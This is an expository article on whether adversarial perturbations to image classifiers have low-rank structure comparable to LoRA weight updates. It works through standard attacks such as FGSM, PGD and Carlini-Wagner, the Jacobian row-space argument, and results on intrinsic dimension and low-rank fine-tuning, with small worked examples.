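# Low-rank structure in adversarial perturbations and the comparison with LoRA

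## What an adversarial perturbation is, and what low-rank can mean

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model, chosen so that the model gives a wrong output. Most research concerns image classifiers. In the stock example, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels another picture that looks identical to a person. The attacker makes the altered picture by adding a faint pattern, and finds the pattern by optimising over every pixel value, about 150,000 of them for a colour image of the usual size. Several research groups have reported that these patterns vary much less freely than 150,000 independent values could. They call this low-rank or low-dimensional structure, but they use the terms for measurements that have little to do with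 one another.

### Size, access and three attacks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave an early formal statement of the problem in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ such that the network assigns $l$ to $x + r$ and $x + r$ is still a valid image. They found very close adversarial images for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise does much less harm. On handwritten digits, perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy to 0%, while Gaussian noise almost twice as large (standard deviation 0.1) left its accuracy at 100%. The direction of the change evidently matters much more than its size, which raises the question of how many harmful directions there are.

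A norm measures the size of a perturbation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats a greyscale image of $h$ by $w$ pixels as a vector with $hw$ entries, and a colour image as a vector with $3hw$ entries. The $\ell_2$ norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single entry. A perturbation budget, usually written $\epsilon$, is the largest size in the chosen norm that an attacker may use.

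The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms can rank two perturbations in opposite orders. Shifting every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, gives a perturbation of size about 0.004 in $\ell_\infty$ and 1.5 in $\ell_2$. Shifting a single value from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation of size 1 in both. The shift of the whole image is invisible, yet it is the larger of the two in $\ell_2$ and 255 times smaller in $\ell_\infty$. Carlini and Wagner do not call any of these norms a perfect measure of what people notice.

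Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attacker has its architecture, parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Those outputs are confidence scores in the score-based case and only the predicted label in the decision-based case. The attacks below are all white-box because they need gradients.

The simplest of them is the fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as the model with weights $\theta$ does worse on image $x$ with correct label $y$. The attacker holds the weights fixed, differentiates the loss with respect to the pixels, and keeps only the signs:

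$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Every entry moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why this crude step works using a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum $w^\top x$. If the $n$ weights have average magnitude $m$, the perturbation shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. Their linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, and the attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised it to 99%.

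Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the corresponding step is the gradient rescaled to length $\epsilon$. For a gradient of $(0.9, 0.1)$, the $\ell_2$ step keeps the nine-to-one ratio, whereas the sign step moves both entries equally and so points in a different direction.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead of one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

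$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ returns the image to the nearest allowed point. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, returning means clipping each entry to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points around the same image, on digits and on small photographs. The runs ended at nearly the same loss but in very different places: the angles between the final perturbations were close to 90°. They took this as a sign that a description of attacks by a subspace misses part of their variety. Some of the spread may simply be left over from the random starting points, so it does not settle how many directions the attack needs.

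Carlini and Wagner turn the problem round. Their attack fixes no budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model choose a target class $t$. In its $\ell_2$ form it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the model's raw score for class $i$, before conversion to probabilities. With $\kappa = 0$, the setting they used, the penalty vanishes once the target has the highest score. The constant $c$ sets the balance between length and success, and a binary search finds a small value of $c$ that still works. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1 they write $x + \delta = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh(u) + 1)$ and optimise over $u$, using the Adam optimiser (a common variant of gradient descent). This attack has a reason to drop any part of the perturbation that contributes nothing to the error. PGD has none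 as long as the result stays inside the budget, so the two need not leave perturbations with the same structure.

### Jacobians, singular values and subspaces

The Jacobian $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of all class scores with respect to all input entries, with $C$ rows, one per class, and $d$ columns, one per input entry. Suppose a toy model has two classes and three pixels, and its Jacobian has rows $(1, 0, 2)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$. By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss computed from the class scores is a weighted sum of these rows, so it has the form $(a, b, 2a + b)$. No choice of $a$ and $b$ gives $(0, 0, 1)$. The possible gradients form the row space of $J(x)$, which here is a two-dimensional subspace (a plane) of the three-dimensional input space.

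For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the row space has at most 1,000 dimensions, while the input space has 150,528. In a neural network, the rows change with the input, so each image has its own row space.

Rank is a property of a matrix: the number of independent rows, which always equals the number of independent columns. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix $A$ as $U \Sigma V^\top$, or equivalently as a sum of rank-one pieces $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, in which $u_i$ and $v_i$ have length one and the singular value $\sigma_i \geq 0$ gives the weight of the piece. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. For

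$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix},$$

the singular values are 5 and 0 for $A$, which has rank one, and 3 and 0.1 for $B$, which has rank two. But $B$ is nearly rank one. Dropping its smaller piece leaves an error of length 0.1 in a matrix of length about 3. Claims about real perturbations are nearly always of this approximate kind. They depend on how much of the matrix one agrees to throw away, and also on which matrix one decomposes in the first place.

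### Five quantities behind one word

One can reshape each colour channel of a single perturbation into a matrix and compute its rank. *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco, 2024) does this because PGD normally works on the flattened vector, where the matrix structure is not visible. For the usual 224-by-224 ImageNet input, a channel has rank at most 224. A channel of rank $r$ is the product of a 224-by-$r$ matrix and an $r$-by-224 matrix, so at $r = 20$ it takes 8,960 numbers to store instead of 50,176. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method for fine-tuning large models, writes its weight updates in the same form.

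*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses "low-rank" in a different sense, for a perturbation that lies in the row space at one input. The dimension of this space cannot exceed the number of classes. The bound applies to directions for the image as one long vector, so stating it does not require reshaping the image.

Different inputs can have different row spaces, even if each row space is small. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has inputs with 3,072 entries, so the row spaces of 308 images would be enough to fill the entire input space if they did not overlap. The overlap has to be measured, by finding the dimension of a subspace shared by many inputs or by several models. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) stacks vectors perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary near many natural images, reports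 that the singular values of the stack fall quickly, and infers that a subspace of dimension $d' \ll d$ contains most of those vectors. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes a similar calculation, with input gradients scaled to length one as the rows. Each row of these matrices has as many entries as a whole image, so a fast decay in the singular values describes many inputs, whereas the same decay in a reshaped channel describes how one perturbation looks.

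Other researchers count how many mutually orthogonal (perpendicular) perturbations fool the model at one input. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found an average of 44.28 for a fully connected network on handwritten digits, with perturbations of $\ell_2$ length up to 5. Of these, an average of 24.87 also fooled another network. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which limits the $\ell_\infty$ norm instead, reports more than 50 orthogonal perturbations for 30% of the tested images on Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier. Tramèr and colleagues call their 25 shared dimensions "large", which is fair for a count of the independent ways an attack can succeed. Allowing larger perturbations generally raises the count.

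Finally, one can confine the attack to a random subspace and measure how few dimensions the subspace can have before the attack fails. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) did this with PGD. On an ImageNet classifier, the success rate fell markedly only when the subspace had less than about 10% of the input dimensions. Because these subspaces are chosen without using the model, success in a small one shows that harmful perturbations are plentiful. It is not evidence that they concentrate in a few special directions. If anything, it shows that an attacker needs to know little about such directions.

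### A classifier on sixteen pixels

These quantities come apart even in a model small enough to work out by hand. Take greyscale images of 4 by 4 pixels and a linear classifier that decides between two classes by the sign of $f(x) = w^\top x + b$. Let the weight vector $w$ be the 4-by-4 identity matrix written out as sixteen numbers, so that the classifier adds up the four diagonal pixels and ignores the rest. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that brings an image to the boundary of a linear classifier:

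$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

Here $\|w\|_2^2 = 4$. An image with $f(x) = 0.8$ reaches the decision boundary when each diagonal pixel is reduced by 0.2, a perturbation of length 0.4, and crosses it with a slightly larger reduction. An image with $f(x) = -0.4$ needs the same pixels increased by 0.1. The minimal perturbation for every image is a multiple of $w$, so all of these perturbations lie on one line and their subspace dimension is one, the lowest possible.

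The perturbation, reshaped into a 4×4 image, is the identity matrix times $-0.2$. Its four singular values are all 0.2, so its matrix rank is 4, the maximum, and it is not even approximately low-rank. Keeping only two of the four rank-one pieces moves the score by 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the attack fails.

The rank also depends on where the pixels are. If we rearrange the pixels of every image so that the four diagonal pixels form the top row, and rearrange the weights to match, the classifier makes the same decisions, and all lengths, angles and subspace dimensions stay the same. But the minimal perturbation becomes a matrix with a single nonzero row, so its rank drops from 4 to 1.

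Conversely, a set of perturbations can consist entirely of rank-one matrices and still have the largest possible subspace dimension. A 4×4 image with one pixel set to 1 and the rest to 0 has rank one, and the sixteen such images span the whole sixteen-dimensional space. Adding the four whose nonzero pixel is on the diagonal gives the identity, which has rank 4, so matrices of rank at most one do not form a subspace. Limiting the rank of a perturbation therefore does not confine an attacker's search to a few fixed directions.

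The same classifier shows how much the remaining counts depend on the budget. For the image with $f(x) = 0.8$, only one direction succeeds at a budget of 0.4. At a budget of 0.8, changing any single diagonal pixel is enough, which gives four mutually orthogonal directions, although the row space still has dimension one. A random four-dimensional subspace captures on average a quarter of the squared length of $w$, so an attacker confined to it typically needs a perturbation about twice the minimal length.

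In April 2026, Liu and colleagues claimed that adversarial perturbations are inherently low-rank, much like the weight updates that LoRA exploits. They supported this with a derivation about the row space and measurements of singular values in image channels. These two kinds of evidence concern different quantities, and it is an open question whether they establish a common structure that an attacker or defender can use the way LoRA uses the structure of weight updates.

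## Low-rank model updates and the comparison with attacks

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset so that it handles a new task. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so each task requires storing another copy of the whole model. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, one copy is 350 GB. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed training and storing only a compressed description of the change to the weights.

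### How LoRA works

Take a layer with a weight matrix $W_0$ of $d$ rows and $k$ columns, which turns an input vector $x$ into $W_0x$. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns:

$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A x.$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Their product $BA$ always has rank at most $r$, which the user sets far below $d$ and $k$. Scaling $BA$ by the constant $\alpha/r$ reduces the need to retune the learning rate for each new rank.

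Hu and colleagues start with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the update is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $BA$, the gradient for $B$ is $GA^\top$ and the gradient for $A$ is $B^\top G$. Only $B$ therefore changes in the first step, and $A$ starts to change once $B$ is nonzero. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change. After training, the user can add the scaled product to $W_0$, and the model then runs as fast as the original.

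The two matrices contain $r(d+k)$ numbers. For a 4096-by-4096 layer at rank 8, that is $8 \times 8192 = 65{,}536$ numbers, or 0.39% of the layer's 16,777,216.

The saving in memory during training is much smaller. The Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, so full fine-tuning holds three numbers per weight, or 50.3 million for this layer, not counting gradients. Liu and colleagues put LoRA's total at $3(d+k)r$, which is 196,608 here, but this leaves out the frozen $W_0$, which has to stay in memory because every forward pass uses it. Including $W_0$ brings the total to 17.0 million, about a third of the total for full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues report a similar ratio for GPT-3, where training memory fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The saved file shrank far more, from 350 GB to 35 MB, when they used rank 4 and adapted only two of the matrices in each attention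 layer.

### Evidence that a small update is enough

LoRA grew out of experiments on how many dimensions training needs. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) describes the basic test. Instead of training all $D$ weights freely, one writes them as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz,$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the random starting weights, $P$ is a fixed random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, and $z$ holds the $d$ numbers to train. One then repeats the training with larger and larger $d$. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ that reaches a set share of full performance, usually 90%.

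The toy problem in the 2018 paper has an intrinsic dimension of 10, a number that depends on how many dimensions the solutions fill. In three dimensions, for example, a random line nearly always meets a given plane but nearly always misses another line. In general, a random flat subspace of dimension $d$ meets a flat set of solutions of dimension $s$ once $d + s \geq D$, where $D$ is the total number of dimensions. An intrinsic dimension of 10 therefore means that the solutions fill all but ten of the available dimensions, so good weights are plentiful. It does not mean that training has ten special directions. The same caution applied to Godfrey and colleagues' attacks in random subspaces of the input.

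*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that the measured intrinsic dimension also depends on the tolerance allowed in the loss and on the optimiser, which can fail to find a solution that the subspace contains. In the same experiments, removing a network's smallest weights and retraining the rest often gave a low loss with fewer parameters than random subspaces needed. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), training in ten random dimensions matched the loss of the full network but took longer.

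In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa by training only 200 parameters, randomly projected into the model's full weight space. This reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. They also found that larger models tend to have a lower intrinsic dimension after the same number of pre-training updates.

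This inspired Hu and colleagues to propose a different hypothesis, that the update to each weight matrix has low rank. The step is a guess, because a random direction in weight space, reshaped into a 4096-by-4096 matrix, almost certainly has rank 4096. All updates could lie on a single line through weight space and still have full matrix rank, as the perturbations of the sixteen-pixel classifier did.

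Hu and colleagues tested updates of different ranks on GPT-3 matrices whose full rank is 12,288. On WikiSQL, where the model turns questions into database queries, adapting the query and value matrices gave 73.4% accuracy at rank 1, 73.8% at rank 8 and 73.5% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning gave 73.8%, and results fluctuated by about half a point between runs. Adapting the query matrices alone was worse at every rank, with accuracy between 68.8% and 70.5%. They also compared the directions learned in separate runs. The strongest direction at rank 8 overlapped clearly with the strongest at rank 64, but most of the others did not, and the researchers suspect that those others are mostly noise from training.

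The accuracy figures show that a low-rank update is enough, but not that fine-tuning without a rank limit would produce one, because LoRA caps the rank at $r$. Hu and colleagues did not expect small ranks to work for every task. They thought that retraining the whole model could certainly do better if the new task were in a language that the model had not seen in pre-training.

### When low-rank fine-tuning falls behind

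*LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, tested the limits of LoRA. It compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen language models, searching for the best learning rate in each condition. On small and medium-sized datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning. When there was more data than the low-rank update could absorb, LoRA learned more slowly than full fine-tuning, and lower ranks fell behind earlier.

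Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. Thinking Machines suspects the cause is the product form $BA$, which changes the training dynamics even when the rank is high enough. Updating only the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues had done, worked less well than updating the MLP layers (the fully connected layers between the attention layers) with about the same number of trainable parameters.

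In reinforcement learning, where the model tries out answers and gets a reward for correct ones, a rank-1 update matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Thinking Machines explains this by arguing that the rewards supply less information than a rank-1 update can store. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each, at roughly one bit of reward per attempt, supply at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 update to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters.

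Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went far below rank-one LoRA with a method they call TinyLoRA. It writes the new weights as

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top,$$

where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the largest singular values of the frozen matrix, the $P_i$ are small fixed random matrices, and only the numbers $v_i$ are trainable. Layers can share the same $v_i$. In the main experiments the frozen part has rank 2, so each matrix update has rank at most 2, and with 13 trainable numbers all possible updates together span at most 13 dimensions. Both the matrix rank and the subspace dimension are tiny here. For comparison, rank-one LoRA on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has about 2.5 million trainable parameters, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026).

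On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning raised this Qwen model's score from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 parameters on worked answers reached only 83%. The gain was much smaller in another comparison in the same paper with a higher baseline, where the untrained model scored 88.2% and training 13 parameters raised this to 91.8%, compared with 91.7% for full fine-tuning. The effect is clearer on harder problems from the AIME 2024 competition, where the score rose from 3.3% to 16.0%, compared with 20.0% for full fine-tuning.

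Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and Llama models barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have been pre-trained on similar problems. One explanation they offer is that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. If they are right, the number 13 reflects how close this model already was to this task and is weak evidence about optimisation in general.

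### Where gradients point and where training makes progress

In separate work on gradients during training, *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found that after a short time the gradient settles into a few directions, about as many as there are classes. These are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply (the top eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). They suggested that learning may happen mostly in these directions.

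Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*, tested the suggestion by removing one part of the gradient or the other. They trained networks with SGD, which is gradient descent on small random batches, until more than 95% of the gradient's length lay in the sharp directions. When they then kept only that part of each step, the loss stopped falling, even though one of the networks was at only about 53% accuracy and could still have improved a lot. When they instead removed the sharp part and kept the small remainder, training continued as well as before.

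Song and colleagues explain the result with a loss in two variables, $L(a,b) = \frac{1}{2}(1000a^2 + b^2)$, shaped like a long narrow valley. Suppose noise from the random batches has pushed $a$ to 0.01 while $b$ is still 1. The gradient is $(10, 1)$, with 99.5% of its length along $a$. But $a$ contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while $b$ contributes 0.5. Steps along $a$ bounce between the walls of the valley, and most of the possible reduction in loss is along $b$. Consistent with this explanation, the alignment in their networks disappeared when, at small learning rates, they used the gradient over all the data instead of small batches.

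Later experiments mostly support this finding. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reproduces it, but also reports that training without the sharp part from the start often diverges at larger learning rates. In *BSFA* (2025) and in *AMUSE* (2026), which uses a newer optimiser called Muon, enlarging the remainder made training faster, while the sharp part mainly affected its stability.

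This result does not count against LoRA, which never projects onto the sharp directions and whose own directions can change as $A$ and $B$ do. It also does not rule out training in small subspaces. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports that training in about 750 or 1,000 dimensions, chosen by how the final weights respond to changes in the initial ones, did little harm to the test loss. But the earlier result does show that an optimiser confined to a few directions may fail even when gradients concentrate there, so this has to be tested directly. The same applies to attacks.

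### Why weight gradients have low rank

Weight gradients do have a built-in reason to be low-rank. Let a layer compute $y = Wx$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. Changing the weight $W_{ij}$ by a small amount changes $y_i$ by that amount times $x_j$, so the derivative of the loss is $g_i x_j$. Collecting all of these gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = g x^\top,$$

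a column times a row, or outer product, which has rank one. *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (2022) has a first-layer gradient of this form for a single training example.

The gradient of a weight matrix over a batch is a sum of outer products, one for each vector that passes through the layer, so its rank is at most the number of vectors. In a language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) has a separate vector. Thirty-two texts of 1,000 tokens give 32,000 outer products, but a 4096-by-4096 matrix cannot have a rank above 4,096, so the bound has no effect. Adam also rescales each entry separately, which can change the rank. The outer-product rule explains the gradient of one example, but the success of rank-one updates after thousands of examples must have another cause, such as many examples requiring similar changes.

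The gradient that an attacker uses is computed from the same signal $g$. If $x$ is the image itself, written as a vector, the gradient with respect to $x$ is $W^\top g$, a weighted sum of the rows of $W$. When this sum is reshaped into a picture, it need not be a column times a row, and for the sixteen-pixel classifier it is not. The mechanism that makes one example's weight gradient rank-one is therefore no reason to expect low rank in the colour channels of a perturbation, and the small row space of the Jacobian is a different mechanism.

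### The two optimisations side by side

| | LoRA fine-tuning | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | the weights, with the data fixed | one input, with the weights fixed |
| Objective | lower the loss on a task | cause an error, usually by raising the loss |
| Constraint | rank at most $r$, no fixed limit on size | size within the budget or as small as possible, no limit on rank |
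| Examples served | a whole dataset, and new examples of the same task | one image, unless the perturbation is universal |
| What rank describes | how many directions of a layer's input the update responds to | the pattern of pixels in a channel, or the span of a set of perturbations |

Liu and colleagues observe that finding a perturbation is an optimisation process, as training is, and ask whether perturbations might share the low-rank structure of model updates. They note that training changes parameters while an attack changes inputs. The similarity is a sound reason to run an experiment, but it would not show that perturbations are low-rank, because an optimisation problem can have a solution of any rank. For example, minimising $\|M - T\|^2$ over all matrices $M$ gives $M = T$, which has full rank if $T$ does. The reason small ranks work in fine-tuning must lie in the pre-trained model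 and the task, so low-rank structure in attacks would need a separate explanation.

The comparison is looser still because the two methods treat rank differently. LoRA limits weight updates to a low rank in advance and still preserves performance, whereas Liu and colleagues look for low rank in perturbations that PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack produce without a rank limit. For a closer match, one could fine-tune a model without restrictions and measure the singular values of the weight update, or limit the rank of a perturbation in advance and test whether it still fools the model.

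Rank also depends less on arbitrary numbering for a weight matrix than for an image. Renumbering the neurons on either side of a layer reorders whole rows or columns of the update, which leaves its rank unchanged. Renumbering pixels can change the rank of a perturbation, as it did for the sixteen-pixel classifier. Low rank in a perturbation's channel reflects the spatial pattern of the attack, whereas low rank in $BA$ means that the update's output depends on only $r$ directions of the layer's input.

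### A perturbation as a rank-one weight change

For a model whose first layer is linear, there is nevertheless an exact link between the two. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the image $x$ changes the layer's output from $Wx$ to $Wx + W\delta$. A change $M$ in the weights has the same effect if $Mx = W\delta$, and one solution is

$$M = \frac{(W\delta)\,x^\top}{\|x\|_2^2},$$

since $x^\top x = \|x\|_2^2$. It follows that

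$$W(x+\delta) = \left(W + \frac{(W\delta)\,x^\top}{\|x\|_2^2}\right)x.$$

All later layers receive the same numbers in both cases, so the model gives the same answer. The weight change is a column times a row, which is the form of a LoRA update with $r = 1$.

For example, let the layer $W$ have rows $(1, 0, 2)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$, with the image $x = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4)$ and the perturbation $\delta = (0.18, 0, 0)$. Then $W\delta = (0.18, 0)$ and $\|x\|_2^2 = 0.36$, so the weight change has first row $(0.1, 0.2, 0.2)$ and second row zero. Its first row times $x$ is $0.02 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.18$, which matches the first entry of $W\delta$.

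The equality holds at this image but generally fails at others. For another image $z$, the weight change shifts the output by $W\delta$ times $x^\top z / \|x\|_2^2$. With $z = (0.5, 0, 0)$, this shift is 0.05, while adding $\delta$ to $z$ would shift the output by 0.18. Each image generally needs its own weight change, and a single matrix that works for many images may need a much higher rank.

The identity also holds for any $\delta$. Random noise gives a rank-one weight change, and so does a perturbation whose channels all have full rank. The change has rank one because it only has to produce the right output at one input, so the identity is not evidence that adversarial perturbations are low-rank.

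A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of the image. The rank-one change usually breaks this pattern, so the changed layer would be fully connected rather than convolutional. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and multiplies each one by the same matrix. A single change to that matrix would have to produce the right shift for every patch, so its rank could be as high as the number of patches.

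Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, apply the same algebra inside language models. An attention layer outputs one vector for a token when the prompt contains some piece of context and another vector when it does not. Call the vector without the context $a$ and the difference that the context makes $\Delta a$. The next fully connected layer, with weights $W$, gives the same output if one removes the context and changes the weights by

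$$\frac{(W\,\Delta a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|_2^2}.$$

Here $a$ corresponds to the image and $\Delta a$ to the perturbation. Dherin and colleagues prove that this weight change has the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of any that produces the required shift, and that it doesn't alter the layer's response to any direction perpendicular to $a$. The model never computes this change, which is different for each token. Where a skip connection carries the attention output around the fully connected layers, Dherin and colleagues add a vector correction, comparable to a change of bias.

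A bias is the constant vector $b$ that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. For a universal perturbation, which adds the same $\delta$ to every image, a bias change is all one needs:

$$W(x+\delta) + b = Wx + (b + W\delta).$$

This holds for every $x$, again ignoring the clipping of pixel values. No change to $W$ alone could have the same effect unless $W\delta$ is zero, because doubling the input would double the effect of the weight change but not the shift from $\delta$. The universal perturbation is closer to fine-tuning in that one change applies to many inputs, but its exact counterpart in the first layer is a vector, for which matrix rank is not a useful measure.

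## The argument from the classifier's Jacobian

Liu and colleagues base their theoretical claim on two short calculations. They find the smallest perturbation that fools a classifier whose scores change linearly with the pixels, and they write out the gradient at each step of an attack such as PGD. Both calculations are sound under their assumptions, but neither shows that adversarial perturbations are low-rank in general.

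### The smallest perturbation when scores are linear

Let $f(x)$ be the vector of $C$ class scores for an image $x$ with $d$ entries, and let $y$ be the correct class. Liu and colleagues look for the perturbation $\delta$ with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm that makes some other class score at least as high as $y$. As the rival they choose $k$, the class with the next-highest score at $x$. For small $\delta$, a first-order expansion gives

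$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\delta.$$

Each score changes by the product of its own row of the Jacobian and $\delta$. If $J_y$ and $J_k$ are the rows of the two classes, then $k$ draws level with $y$ once

$$f_k(x) + J_k\delta \geq f_y(x) + J_y\delta.$$

Let $w = J_k - J_y$ be the difference between the rows and $m = f_y(x) - f_k(x)$ the margin. The condition becomes $w^\top \delta \geq m$.

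Many perturbations meet this condition. The shortest one points along $w$, because any component perpendicular to $w$ adds length and leaves $w^\top\delta$ unchanged. Substituting $\delta = tw$ into $w^\top\delta = m$ gives $t = m/\|w\|_2^2$, so

$$\delta^* = \frac{m}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad \|\delta^*\|_2 = \frac{m}{\|w\|_2}.$$

This is the DeepFool formula for a linear classifier, applied to the gap between two scores. Because $w$ is one row of the Jacobian minus another, $\delta^*$ lies in the row space, which has at most $C$ dimensions. Liu and colleagues conclude that $\delta^*$ is inherently low-rank, since $C$ is usually far smaller than $d$.

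They give no numerical example, but a made-up classifier with three classes and four pixels is enough to check the steps. Let its rows be $J_y = (1,0,2,0)$, $J_k = (0,2,0,0)$ and $J_3 = (0,0,0,1)$, with a margin of $m = 3$. Then $w = (-1,2,-2,0)$, which has squared length 9, and

$$\delta^* = \tfrac{3}{9}\,w = \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{2}{3}, 0\right),$$

which has length 1. It lowers the score of $y$ by 5/3 and raises the score of $k$ by 4/3, closing the gap of 3 exactly. Every vector in this row space has the form $(a, 2b, 2a, c)$, with a third entry twice the first, and $\delta^*$ has this form.

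The class with the second-highest score isn't always the easiest to reach. Suppose the third row were $(0,0,0,10)$ and class 3 trailed $y$ by 4. Class 3 would tie with $y$ after a perturbation of length $4/\sqrt{105} \approx 0.39$, although it starts further behind than $k$. DeepFool accounts for this by comparing $m/\|w\|_2$ across all rival classes. This affects the perturbation's length, but the perturbation stays in the row space because the difference between any two rows is also in that space.

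The term "low-rank" is a bigger problem. Any single vector lies on a line, so it means little that one perturbation lies in a space of at most $C$ dimensions. The result is informative only because the model and the image fix the Jacobian's row space in advance, and that space contains the minimal perturbation towards every wrong class. But the row space also contains $-\delta^*$, which widens the margin in favour of the correct class, and an untrained network with $C$ outputs obeys the same bound. The bound therefore follows from the number of outputs and doesn't explain why the model is vulnerable.

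### Gradients in an iterative attack

At step $t$ of an attack, the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = J(x+\delta_t)^\top v_t,$$

where $v_t$ contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to the $C$ scores. By the chain rule, each gradient therefore lies in the row space at the current image. The formula is exact wherever the derivatives exist, with no linear approximation. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same expression for a one-step attack and works out the effect on the scores. They change by a multiple of $JJ^\top v$, plus an error that grows with the square of the step size.

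With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a bound of $C - 1$ holds, which Liu and colleagues do not mention. If the model gives class $i$ the probability $p_i$, the entry of $v$ is $p_i$ for each wrong class and $p_y - 1$ for the correct one. These entries sum to zero, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,(J_i - J_y),$$

a weighted sum of $C - 1$ differences between rows. The lost dimension corresponds to raising all scores equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, only a single line of possible gradients remains. For ImageNet the bound falls from 1,000 to 999, which hardly matters.

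Suppose the scores in the four-pixel example are 3, 0 and −1. The gradient is then about $(-0.06, 0.09, -0.13, 0.02)$. It is about 10 degrees from $w$ because it also pushes slightly towards class 3.

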